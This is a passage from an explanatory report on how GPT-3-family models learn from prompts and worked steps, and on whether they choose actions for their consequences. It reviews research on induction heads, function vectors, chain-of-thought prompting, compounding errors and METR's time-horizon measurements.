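A model that succeeds with "foo" and "bar" has learned something from the prompt, but perhaps only which word stands for which, since it may have already learned in training to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In a test that comes closer to learning a new mapping, researchers invented a rule that divides lists of 16 numbers into two groups and showed the models 16 examples of each group. The largest Codex model, which OpenAI built for writing code, beat guessing by 19 points, and smaller ones by at most 9. So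 a large enough model can learn parts of a mapping from its prompt. For the original GPT-3, the label experiments mostly suggest that it recognised familiar tasks.

### Inferring a hidden task

One account uses the same mathematics to explain recognition and at least some learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. A biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from the earlier text. The same ability could let it infer which task a set of demonstrations has in common.

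The prediction is then an average over possible tasks, in which each task counts in proportion to how probable it is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The Σ means that one adds up the results for all tasks. (Xie and colleagues call the tasks "concepts" and write an integral, which also covers tasks that vary continuously.) Bayes' rule gives the last factor:

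P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

The last term here is the prior, the probability of the task before the model has seen any demonstrations. Suppose that the only two possible tasks are normal labelling and flipped labelling, and that the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of normal. Suppose also that each flipped example is nine times likelier under the flipped task. This would be the case if 90% of labels follow the rule of the task and 10% are mistakes. Each flipped example multiplies the odds by nine:

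| Flipped examples in the prompt | Odds, flipped to normal | Probability of the flipped task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 98.5% |

After three examples, the probability of the label "negative" for a new favourable review is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%, up from about 11% before any examples. The predictor now favours the opposite label, although the only change is in the probabilities it assigns to two rules it had from the start.

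Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this for documents that an idealised random process generates. A prompt that lists names and nationalities is unlike the training text, because it jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way that biographies rarely do. But if each demonstration provides more evidence about the task than these unnatural jumps take away, the weight of every wrong task shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, and the predictions approach the best possible ones. This agrees with the general shape of GPT-3's learning curves.

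They also trained small networks on artificial documents from five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but not when the training documents all came from one concept or when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. In this experiment the networks could select a known task but could not learn a new one. That doesn't rule out learning in larger models, whose training text contains far more tasks and many parts that a model might recombine. For example, if "foo" can stand for any class, a task that uses it as a label is partly new and partly familiar.

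The Bayesian account also explains why random labels reduce accuracy so little. If eight of 16 labels are right and eight are wrong, the factors of nine cancel and the odds stay at 99 to 1. But the split is often less even, and with the numbers above, ten wrong labels would make the flipped task more likely. Ten or more labels are wrong in about 23% of random draws, so accuracy would drop by about 18 points, far more than Min and colleagues found. For GPT-3, the factor of nine is clearly much too high. If its prior odds were 99 to 1 and 32 reversed labels brought them to exactly even, each label would count for a factor of only about 1.15. One can always choose such numbers afterwards, which makes the account harder to refute than a good explanation should be.

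If a predictor treats demonstrations as independent evidence, their order should not affect its answer, because the evidence multiplies to the same result in any order. But order strongly affects GPT-3's answers. Even in Xie and colleagues' artificial setting, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites other researchers' finding that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a predictor's forecasts not drift on average when it adds its own predictions to the data. A Bayesian learner must have this property whenever the order of the data carries no information. Supporters have continued to refine the Bayesian account despite these objections. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), for example, interprets the way large models adapt to flipped labels as Bayesian updating. Bayesian inference is probably best treated as a rough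 description of what these models compute, rather than an explanation of how they compute it.

### Induction heads

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out how a model uses its demonstrations. Outsiders could never do this with GPT-3 because OpenAI did not release its weights. They could only send it prompts and record the words it produced and some of their probabilities. All the internal evidence below comes from other transformers, the same general type of model as GPT-3, and applying it to GPT-3 is an inference from their similar design and training.

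A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which compare the current position with earlier ones, give more weight to those that match by criteria learned in training, and add information from them to the current vector.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated sequence. Suppose that a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. The pair works as follows:

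1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions whose record matches "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. This second head, called the induction head, raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

(Real models often split a name into several tokens, but the principle is the same.) The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. In the tea-and-letter prompt from the beginning of this report, the rule would be enough to predict a colon after "First step".

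Copying alone wouldn't classify a new review, but Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also match text that is similar rather than identical. They gave a model with about 13 billion parameters lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same category. It could then copy their numbers, which amounts to few-shot classification by looking up similar cases.

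Their broader claim is that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not by its accuracy on few-shot tasks. Early in training, this advantage, measured in −log P, jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same short period. An advantage of 0.4 means that the model gives the actual token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in this way, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form induction heads.

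Removing heads from trained models gives more direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models made up only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not do this with their large models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. So induction heads matter in ordinary language models too, but the 3-billion-parameter result suggests that larger models may have additional ways of using their context.

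In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how these heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer. They found that changes along three directions in the space of the model's weights account for the emergence of an induction head, and that the training time this takes grows with the square of the context length. These results support the view that a simple prediction task can produce the mechanism without anything resembling a goal in the training data.

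An induction head represents what came after something similar earlier in the text, but not whether repeating it would be useful. After induction heads had formed, Olsson and colleagues' models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a Harry Potter passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. GPT-3's bias towards repeating labels looks much the same, and induction heads could well cause it, although nobody could check this inside GPT-3.

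### Function vectors

Induction heads look for matching examples, but some models also seem to condense a set of examples into a summary of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such a summary in GPT-J and several larger open models. They used more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Their procedure has four steps:

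1. Give the model many prompts that demonstrate one task, and record the average output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Give it prompts with shuffled answers, from which it cannot work out the task.
3. Replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Take the heads with the largest effect across tasks (ten of them in GPT-J) and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

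The sum is the function vector for that task. The researchers then added it to a middle layer of the model while it processed a prompt without demonstrations. On six representative tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so they indicate how much of the demonstrations' effect the vector reproduces.

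This result is causal, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation between a pattern of activity and a task. It also partly explains task recognition. Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation that later layers carry out, rather than containing the opposite of every word. The demonstrations select a procedure that the model learned in training. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still describes the effect as robust across various tasks, and applies the same method to the understanding of negated sentences.

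A function vector resembles a goal in some ways, since it is a compact internal state that persists across different prompts and makes the model do a particular thing, such as produce opposites. But it can trigger that operation even when the result defeats the purpose of the text. In one test, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the beginning of a sentence saying that a word "can be understood as a synonym for", and added the vector for opposites. Although the sentence called for a synonym, GPT-J produced the word's opposite in 52.7% of cases, compared with 2.4% without the vector.

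This experiment is an imperfect test of goals, because stimulating someone's brain could also make her do something she doesn't want, without showing that she normally acts without goals. The experiment does show that the vector represents which operation to perform. To represent an outcome, the model would need a state that stands for a result and leads to whichever operation is needed in the situation to get that result.

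### Learning inside the forward pass

On a more ambitious account, the network runs a learning algorithm while it reads the prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, argue that the layers of a transformer can work like steps of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The transformer's weights stay fixed, while each layer updates a small temporary model of the task that exists only in the vectors.

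A tiny example shows how this could work. Suppose the prompt pairs the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, and then gives the new input 3. Let the temporary model be "multiply by w", with w starting at 0. Its error on the demonstrations is

E(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of demonstration i. Gradient descent changes w in the direction that reduces the error:

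new w = w − η Σ xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)

η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the first step moves w from 0 to 1, so the prediction for the input 3 is 3. The second step moves w to 1.5 and the third to 1.75, so the prediction rises to 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching the right answer, 6.

Attention can carry out this kind of step. After the first step, w is η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is η Σ (xᵢ·x)yᵢ. This is a sum of the earlier outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. A simplified attention head computes the same kind of sum, since it compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them. Induction heads are similar because they also use earlier cases according to how well they match.

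Von Oswald and colleagues also trained transformers consisting only of attention layers on simple regression problems, where the task is to fit numerical data, and report strong evidence that training produces such a network. Deeper networks learned a faster variant of gradient descent. If something similar happens in large language models, they could learn mappings that are absent from their training text, which would make the largest Codex model's success with lists of numbers less surprising.

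There are good reasons, however, to doubt that GPT-3 runs a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that a transformer may be able to implement an algorithm without training finding the weights for it. The evidence that training does find them comes from networks trained on random regression problems, whereas GPT-3 was trained on web pages and books, where predicting the next token rarely involves regression.

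Even for regression, researchers disagree about the algorithm. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a second-order method instead, which also uses the rate at which the slope of the error changes. In the example above, the slope at w = 0 has size 10 and changes by 5 for each unit of w, so a second-order step goes straight to 10/5 = 2, the correct value. Different algorithms can reach the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't identify the algorithm that produced it. The simple version of the account also has trouble explaining why GPT-3's answers can change when the demonstrations are reordered, because the error is a sum over all demonstrations and is the same in any order.

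### Does an inner optimiser have a goal?

Optimisation inside the network looks the most like means-end behaviour of all these mechanisms. The expression w·xᵢ − yᵢ is the difference between the temporary model's prediction and the demonstration's answer, and each step reduces such differences. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver also finds a difference and applies an operator that reduces it. If a transformer optimises in this way, then unlike an induction head, it represents something like a target, and its layers bring the prediction closer to that target.

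The resemblance is weaker under Dickinson and Balleine's criterion, which is whether behaviour depends on what it brings about. Gradient descent follows a fixed formula. With η = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 5, overshooting the right value of 2. The next step takes it to −2.5, even further from 2, and the error keeps growing. The formula includes no check on whether the last step helped. For much the same reason, Hershberger's chicks kept running towards a food cup that moved away from them. Training may well find a step size that works for typical prompts, but then the step is useful because of past selection, as running towards food usually is for a chick.

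The value of the outcome doesn't affect the computation either. If the right answer set off an unwanted alarm, as in the addition prompt imagined earlier, the inner procedure would still fit the number pairs and arrive at 6, because its error measures only the fit to past examples. A model might withhold the answer because of the alarm, but some other part of the network would have to cause this. Fitting the demonstrations is an objective only in the mathematical sense, since it isn't an outcome that the answer is meant to produce in the world.

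The optimisation account makes few-shot performance look slightly more like goal-directed behaviour, because the computation reduces some quantity, but the account doesn't include an outcome that the model wants. It could matter more if the demonstrations contained actions and rewards, because a rule fitted to them might extrapolate to actions with higher rewards than any in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues also mention mesa-optimisation, the worry that a trained model might itself carry out an optimisation with its own objective. They call in-context learning "an obvious future mechanism" for this, and leave open whether it happens today.

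None of these mechanisms rules out means-end reasoning after the network has identified the task. In the prompt about the woman and the drinks machine, the demonstrations show her pressing the left button for tea each time. They fit two tasks equally well: "name the button she pressed before" and "name the button that gets her what she wants". An induction head that matches the earlier lines would make "left" more likely. A model that identifies the second task still has to work out that tea now makes her ill and that the right button gives coffee. A vector that selects this task would not contain the answer, just as the vector for opposites does not contain the opposite of every word. Researchers would have to go beyond identifying the shared task, by finding internal states that represent the drinks and changing them, to learn whether later layers compute the answer from the consequences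 of each button.

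## Multi-step instructions and worked solutions

When a model writes out its intermediate steps, researchers can study them without access to the model's internals. They can check whether each step is correct, or remove the steps and see whether the answer gets worse. The demonstrations in the 2020 arithmetic tests left out intermediate steps, but in 2022 several teams included them in their prompts. Most of these teams tested models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so we need to know what that training changed before applying their results to the original GPT-3.

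### Continuing an instruction instead of obeying it

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3, in one line of French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests instead of a story, including one for a story about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. Another prompt showed some code and asked what a certain list in it was for, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without picking one. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, and GPT-3 did answer the code question around half the time.

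Both outputs make sense as predictions. A line that asks for a story about a frog could easily come from a list of writing exercises, and a question about code could come from an exam. If the prompt first shows two requests, each followed by a story, a story becomes the likely continuation of a third request.

This shows only that GPT-3 did not reliably do what the user wanted. It could still have had goals, since a person who thought someone had handed her an unfinished list of exercises would also add to the list.

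### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The researchers trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give a higher score to the output that people preferred.
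3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the model from step 1 towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The reward model's scores have a simple meaning. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. In step 3, the model receives one prompt and writes one answer, the reward model scores it, and the round ends. The score therefore depends on the text of the answer and not on what happens when somebody acts on it. (Whether reinforcement learning can still make a model an agent is a separate question.)

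Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Better prompting closed part of the gap. Two of the researchers competed to find a few-shot prompt to put before a request so that GPT-3 would follow it, and each spent an hour looking. With the winning prompt, raters preferred GPT-3's answers to the largest InstructGPT model's 29% of the time instead of 15%.

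These figures measure the contractors' preferences, which are not quite the same as how well a model follows instructions, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But they also judged that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and missed the task entirely less often. The comparison may have been unfair to GPT-3, because the test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated it with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

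So most of the instruction following that people associate with "GPT-3" came from later training, though the underlying skills may not have. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. That is a reasonable guess, but a small amount of training can change a model a lot, so comparing the models directly on the same problems gives better evidence.

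### Written steps as input

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed few-shot prompting only by including the working in each demonstration. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after a demonstration without working, but after one with working it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the right answer.

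Each time the network runs to produce a token, it goes through the same fixed number of layers. To answer directly, it has to deal with both calculations before it produces the "9". If it writes the steps, the "3" becomes part of the text that the network reads in the next run, and only 3 + 6 is left to do. For a question q, two steps s₁ and s₂, and an answer a, the chain rule gives

P(s₁, s₂, a | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × P(a | q, s₁, s₂)

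Both later factors are conditioned on the first step, s₁, so it can affect everything that follows. But s₁ itself is conditioned only on the question. The step is equally useful whether the model writes it because something in its computation represents that s₂ will depend on it, or because worked solutions in the training text usually begin this way.

### Results for the GPT-3 family

The model that Wei and colleagues label "GPT-3" is text-davinci-002. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical word problems, demonstrations that included worked solutions raised its accuracy from 15.6% to 46.9%. On problems with a single operation, its accuracy fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. Smaller models did not benefit, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K.

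The researchers also used a calculator to redo the sums in text-davinci-002's working, which raised its score only from 46.9% to 49.6%. Most of its remaining mistakes must therefore have come from choosing the wrong calculation rather than from arithmetic, and choosing the right next step is the part that matters for means-end behaviour.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the demonstrations and began the answer with "Let's think step by step." In a second prompt, they gave the model its own working and asked for the final number. They are among the few who tested davinci, the original base model. The table gives accuracy on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems that still need more than one step. The second model, text-davinci-001, is an earlier instruction-tuned version.

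| Prompt | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight demonstrations without working | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with working | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

Davinci did better than text-davinci-001 when the prompt included eight worked solutions, but much worse when it included only the instruction to think step by step. This supports OpenAI's claim about unlocking, at least for these problems, because the base model could write useful steps once the prompt made them the likely continuation. The much higher scores of text-davinci-002 are harder to interpret, since OpenAI built it on a different base model that was also trained on code.

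Sources disagree somewhat about how much worked solutions help davinci, the original GPT-3. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) mention in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that worked solutions did not help it much in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their problems came from GSM8K and a set of factual questions, so the most likely explanation is that davinci could manage the short chains of reasoning in MultiArith but not harder ones.

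### Does the answer depend on the steps?

A model's written working might play no part in producing its answer. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, because further queries to GPT-3 were limited and expensive. One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". LaMDA got 5.8% right when the demonstrations gave only answers and 77.5% when they showed working before the answer. When the working came after the answer, it got 0.0%. When a row of dots replaced the working, which allows extra computation but no written steps, it got 7.2%. On GSM8K, working raised LaMDA's score from 6.5% to 14.3%, while the two altered formats left it at about 6%.

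LaMDA's answers therefore depended on real steps coming before them in the text. In this sense, the model used the result of a step. The father in Newell and Simon's example does something more, because he telephones only to get the result. We can test whether a model writes a step for the sake of its result by looking at what happens when the step is not needed.

Kojima and colleagues found some cases of this among text-davinci-002's mistakes. One problem was to find how much Adam spent on a ferris wheel ride, given that he bought 13 fair tickets at 9 dollars each and had 4 left after the ride. The model calculated that he used 9 tickets, which cost 81 dollars, the correct answer. It then subtracted 81 from the price of all 13 tickets and answered 36. In another problem, it calculated the correct restaurant bill of 35 dollars and then added the number of children, who ate free.

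These solutions seem to continue after the problem is solved because another calculation often comes next in such texts. They were not typical, though. Kojima and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, and found one unnecessary step in 10% of the wrong answers and sound working in 94% of the correct ones. People also sometimes keep calculating after they have the answer, usually because they have lost track of the question. The extra steps are evidence that text-davinci-002 didn't reliably check whether its results answered the question, but not that it never did.

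Another prompt comes close to changing the goal itself by beginning the answer with "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." Accuracy on MultiArith fell from 78.7% to 18.7%. If the model had ignored the last few words, accuracy would have stayed near 79%, and if it had reliably followed them, accuracy would have dropped to almost zero. The model may often have followed the instruction to reach a wrong answer. But 18.7% is also close to the 17.7% it scored with the question alone and the 15.5% it scored when the answer began with "Abrakadabra!", so the odd wording may have stopped it from writing useful steps. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the solutions that were correct until the last line.

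### Faulty demonstrations

If models learn to reason from the worked solutions in a prompt, nonsensical solutions should lower their accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with text-davinci-002. In one of their problems, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The proper solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The faulty version calculates that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number not found in the problem, to get 39. The researchers wrote faulty solutions like this for every demonstration but kept the correct final answers.

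They also tried shuffling the steps, and replacing the working with working about other people, things and numbers. The next table shows the results on 800 GSM8K problems. The last column shows how many of the intermediate numbers needed for the solution appeared in the model's own working.

| Demonstrations | Correct answers | Needed intermediate numbers found |
|---|---|---|
| No working | 15.4% | – |
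| Correct working | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| Faulty reasoning | 39.5% | 39.8% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1% | 25.2% |
| Working unrelated to the question | 11.0% | 9.6% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept over 80% of its performance when the examples in the prompt contained faulty reasoning. It kept about 73% of the gain over prompts without worked steps, which is less striking but still most of it. When the model's final answers were right, its own steps were almost always valid, although the prompt contained no valid solution to copy. As with Min and colleagues' random labels, the examples mostly showed the model what kind of text to write, and its ability to write sensible steps came from training.

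text-davinci-002 did more than follow the form of the demonstrations, because it produced useful steps where imitating everything about them would have produced useless ones. But it did imitate irrelevant working, and demonstrations that contained it brought the score below the score without any working. This is possibly because irrelevant working is an easy pattern to continue, while each faulty solution was wrong in its own way and so gave the model no consistent method to copy. A sharper test would use the same wrong method in every demonstration, as the experiments with reversed labels did for classification.

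Later models depended even less on the reasoning in the prompt. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused Wang and colleagues' faulty demonstrations and found that the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed the symbols in the demonstrations but not the logic. Their main results are for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and they report that GPT-3 and Codex behaved similarly. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 10.1% when the demonstrations showed no working and 27.4% when they did. It still scored 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the demonstrations, so that a boy started with α toys and ended up with α + λ = π. On questions about dates, PaLM did about as well when the demonstrations contained impossible dates such as 31 April 3069. Deleting the numbers and dates removed the benefit of the working.

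Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the steps mainly guide the model to the right symbols to copy from the question, and that the pattern leads it to write sentences that resemble correct answers. Their results don't quite support this. A pupil shown α + λ = π could also learn to add the two quantities, because the Greek letters replace the particular numbers but keep the method. And copying the right numbers from a question is not enough to get the right total.

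The format of the demonstrations still matters a great deal. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked solutions to common-sense questions before testing it on mathematics. On a multiple-choice test, which had the same format as the demonstrations, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from mathematical demonstrations. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, accuracy rose only from 17.7% to 27.0%, whereas mathematical demonstrations raised it to 88.2%.

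### Knowing both steps but not combining them

A model may be able to do each of two steps and still fail when a question requires both. Press and colleagues (2022) called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that they tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-fact questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

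The gap is the proportion of cases in which a model answers two questions correctly but gets a third, which combines them, wrong. For a book, the first two might be who wrote it and when that author was born, and the third when the author of the book was born. In symbols, the first question goes from x to f(x), the second from f(x) to g(f(x)), and the third directly from x to g(f(x)). *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms that the gap exists in newer models, mainly from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and for a wider range of tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

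The gap rules out missing knowledge as the reason for the failure, because the model has the fact it needs but does not use it to get the next one. Writing the first fact down helps. Wang and colleagues used 125 questions that Press and colleagues had constructed, and found that worked demonstrations raised text-davinci-002's score, which measured overlap with the correct answer, from 20.6 to 45.2. One demonstration asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, and its working gives first his son, Krishna Shah, and then Krishna's child, Rudra Shah. Once "Krishna Shah" is in the text, only a one-step question remains.

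Success on multi-step problems can also mislead. Dziri and colleagues argue in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers may solve such problems by matching parts of them to partial solutions from training, without a general method for combining steps. For example, a model might multiply 24 by 42 by joining fragments it had often seen, such as 24 × 2 = 48. It would then do well on problems with familiar fragments and fail on those with rarer ones, even though the same method of multiplication works for both.

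On this account, the model produces a step because it appeared in similar problems in the past, which is close to the pattern-completion reading. But people also remember their times tables and use them for a purpose. Where the steps came from matters less than whether the model would leave out a familiar step that no longer helped.

### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of success is then pⁿ. For 20 steps, this is about 36% if p is 0.95 and about 82% if p is 0.99.

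| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The last column follows from solving pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to argue that small improvements in single-step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can make a large difference on long tasks.

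The same arithmetic makes long tasks a poor test of goal-directedness. A system that chooses every step for what it leads to, but carries out 5% of steps wrongly, completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. A system that follows a memorised routine and carries out 1% of steps wrongly completes the same task 82% of the time, provided the routine is right for it. Judging goal-directedness by success would therefore rank the second system higher, even though only the first chooses its steps for what they lead to.

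In practice, errors are often not independent. In Wei and colleagues' last-letter task, the demonstrations used two words, and PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved about 99% of problems of that length. With the same risk of error per word, it should have solved about 98% of four-word problems. It solved 94.8% with three words and 63.0% with four. The model probably became less reliable at each step as the problems grew longer than those in the demonstrations. A model's own errors could also make it less reliable, because they become part of the text it continues, and mistakes in that text make further mistakes more likely.

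Error correction breaks the independence assumption in the other direction. If a model makes an error in 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five errors, only 1% of steps contain a lasting error, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* first assumes that models have constant accuracy and do not correct themselves, then notes that real models violate both assumptions.

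Correcting an error is also better evidence of means-end behaviour than a long run of correct steps, because a system has to detect the error and change what it does next. But the training text contains many examples of people correcting themselves, and a model could write a correction because one often follows similar sentences. It would be stronger evidence if a model repaired errors that would affect the result and ignored equally visible ones that wouldn't.

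### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human with the relevant expertise.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

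P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half.

*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original data, lists a horizon of 8.9 seconds for davinci-002, compared with 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. It gives davinci-002 the 2020 release date of GPT-3, so METR seems to have used OpenAI's later replacement in place of the original model. METR (2026) did not revise this figure when it updated its tasks and software in January. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, and it names GPT-3 among those that would have needed significant changes to the program that lets a model use tools.

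Newer models can do far longer tasks. The 2025 paper reports a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and finds that horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

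The narrow range of tasks is another limitation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. A model with a horizon of several hours in programming might have a much shorter one in other domains.

Greater reliability alone could in principle produce this growth, without any change in how the model chose its steps. If every second of human work were one independent step, a horizon of 8.9 seconds would correspond to an error rate of about 7.5% per step, and a horizon of 110 minutes to about 0.01%. But reliability is probably not the only cause, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning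 and tool use.

Of these causes, adapting to mistakes is the most relevant to goals, because it makes a model's later actions depend on the results of its earlier ones. But time horizons don't distinguish its effect from those of the other causes, and a success rate cannot replace a devaluation test.

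## Tasks where actions must be chosen for their consequences

A few studies gave GPT-3 models problems in which an action is worth taking only for what it leads to. The most informative is Binz and Schulz's *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), which tested GPT-3 on experiments that psychologists had designed for people. Some of these experiments show both whether and how a participant solves a task.

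Binz and Schulz call their model "Davinci", the largest of four GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. In 2022 that name could mean the base model or the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, and they don't specify which one they used. Their results may therefore not hold for a model trained only on next-token prediction.

### The two-step task

In the two-step task, a player travels through space looking for treasure. Each round goes as follows:

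1. The player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y.
2. The ship reaches the planet she chose 70% of the time. Otherwise it lands on the other planet.
3. On either planet, she picks one of two local aliens to trade with.
4. The alien hands over treasure or junk. Each alien has its own chance of giving treasure, between 25% and 75% at the start, and these chances drift slowly during the game.

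Suppose the player boards the ship to X, lands on Y by accident and gets treasure there. If she simply repeats whatever paid off, she will board the ship to X again. If she thinks about where the treasure came from, she will board the ship to Y, because that is the likelier way back to the generous alien. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. (The "model" here is a representation of how the environment works, not a language model.)

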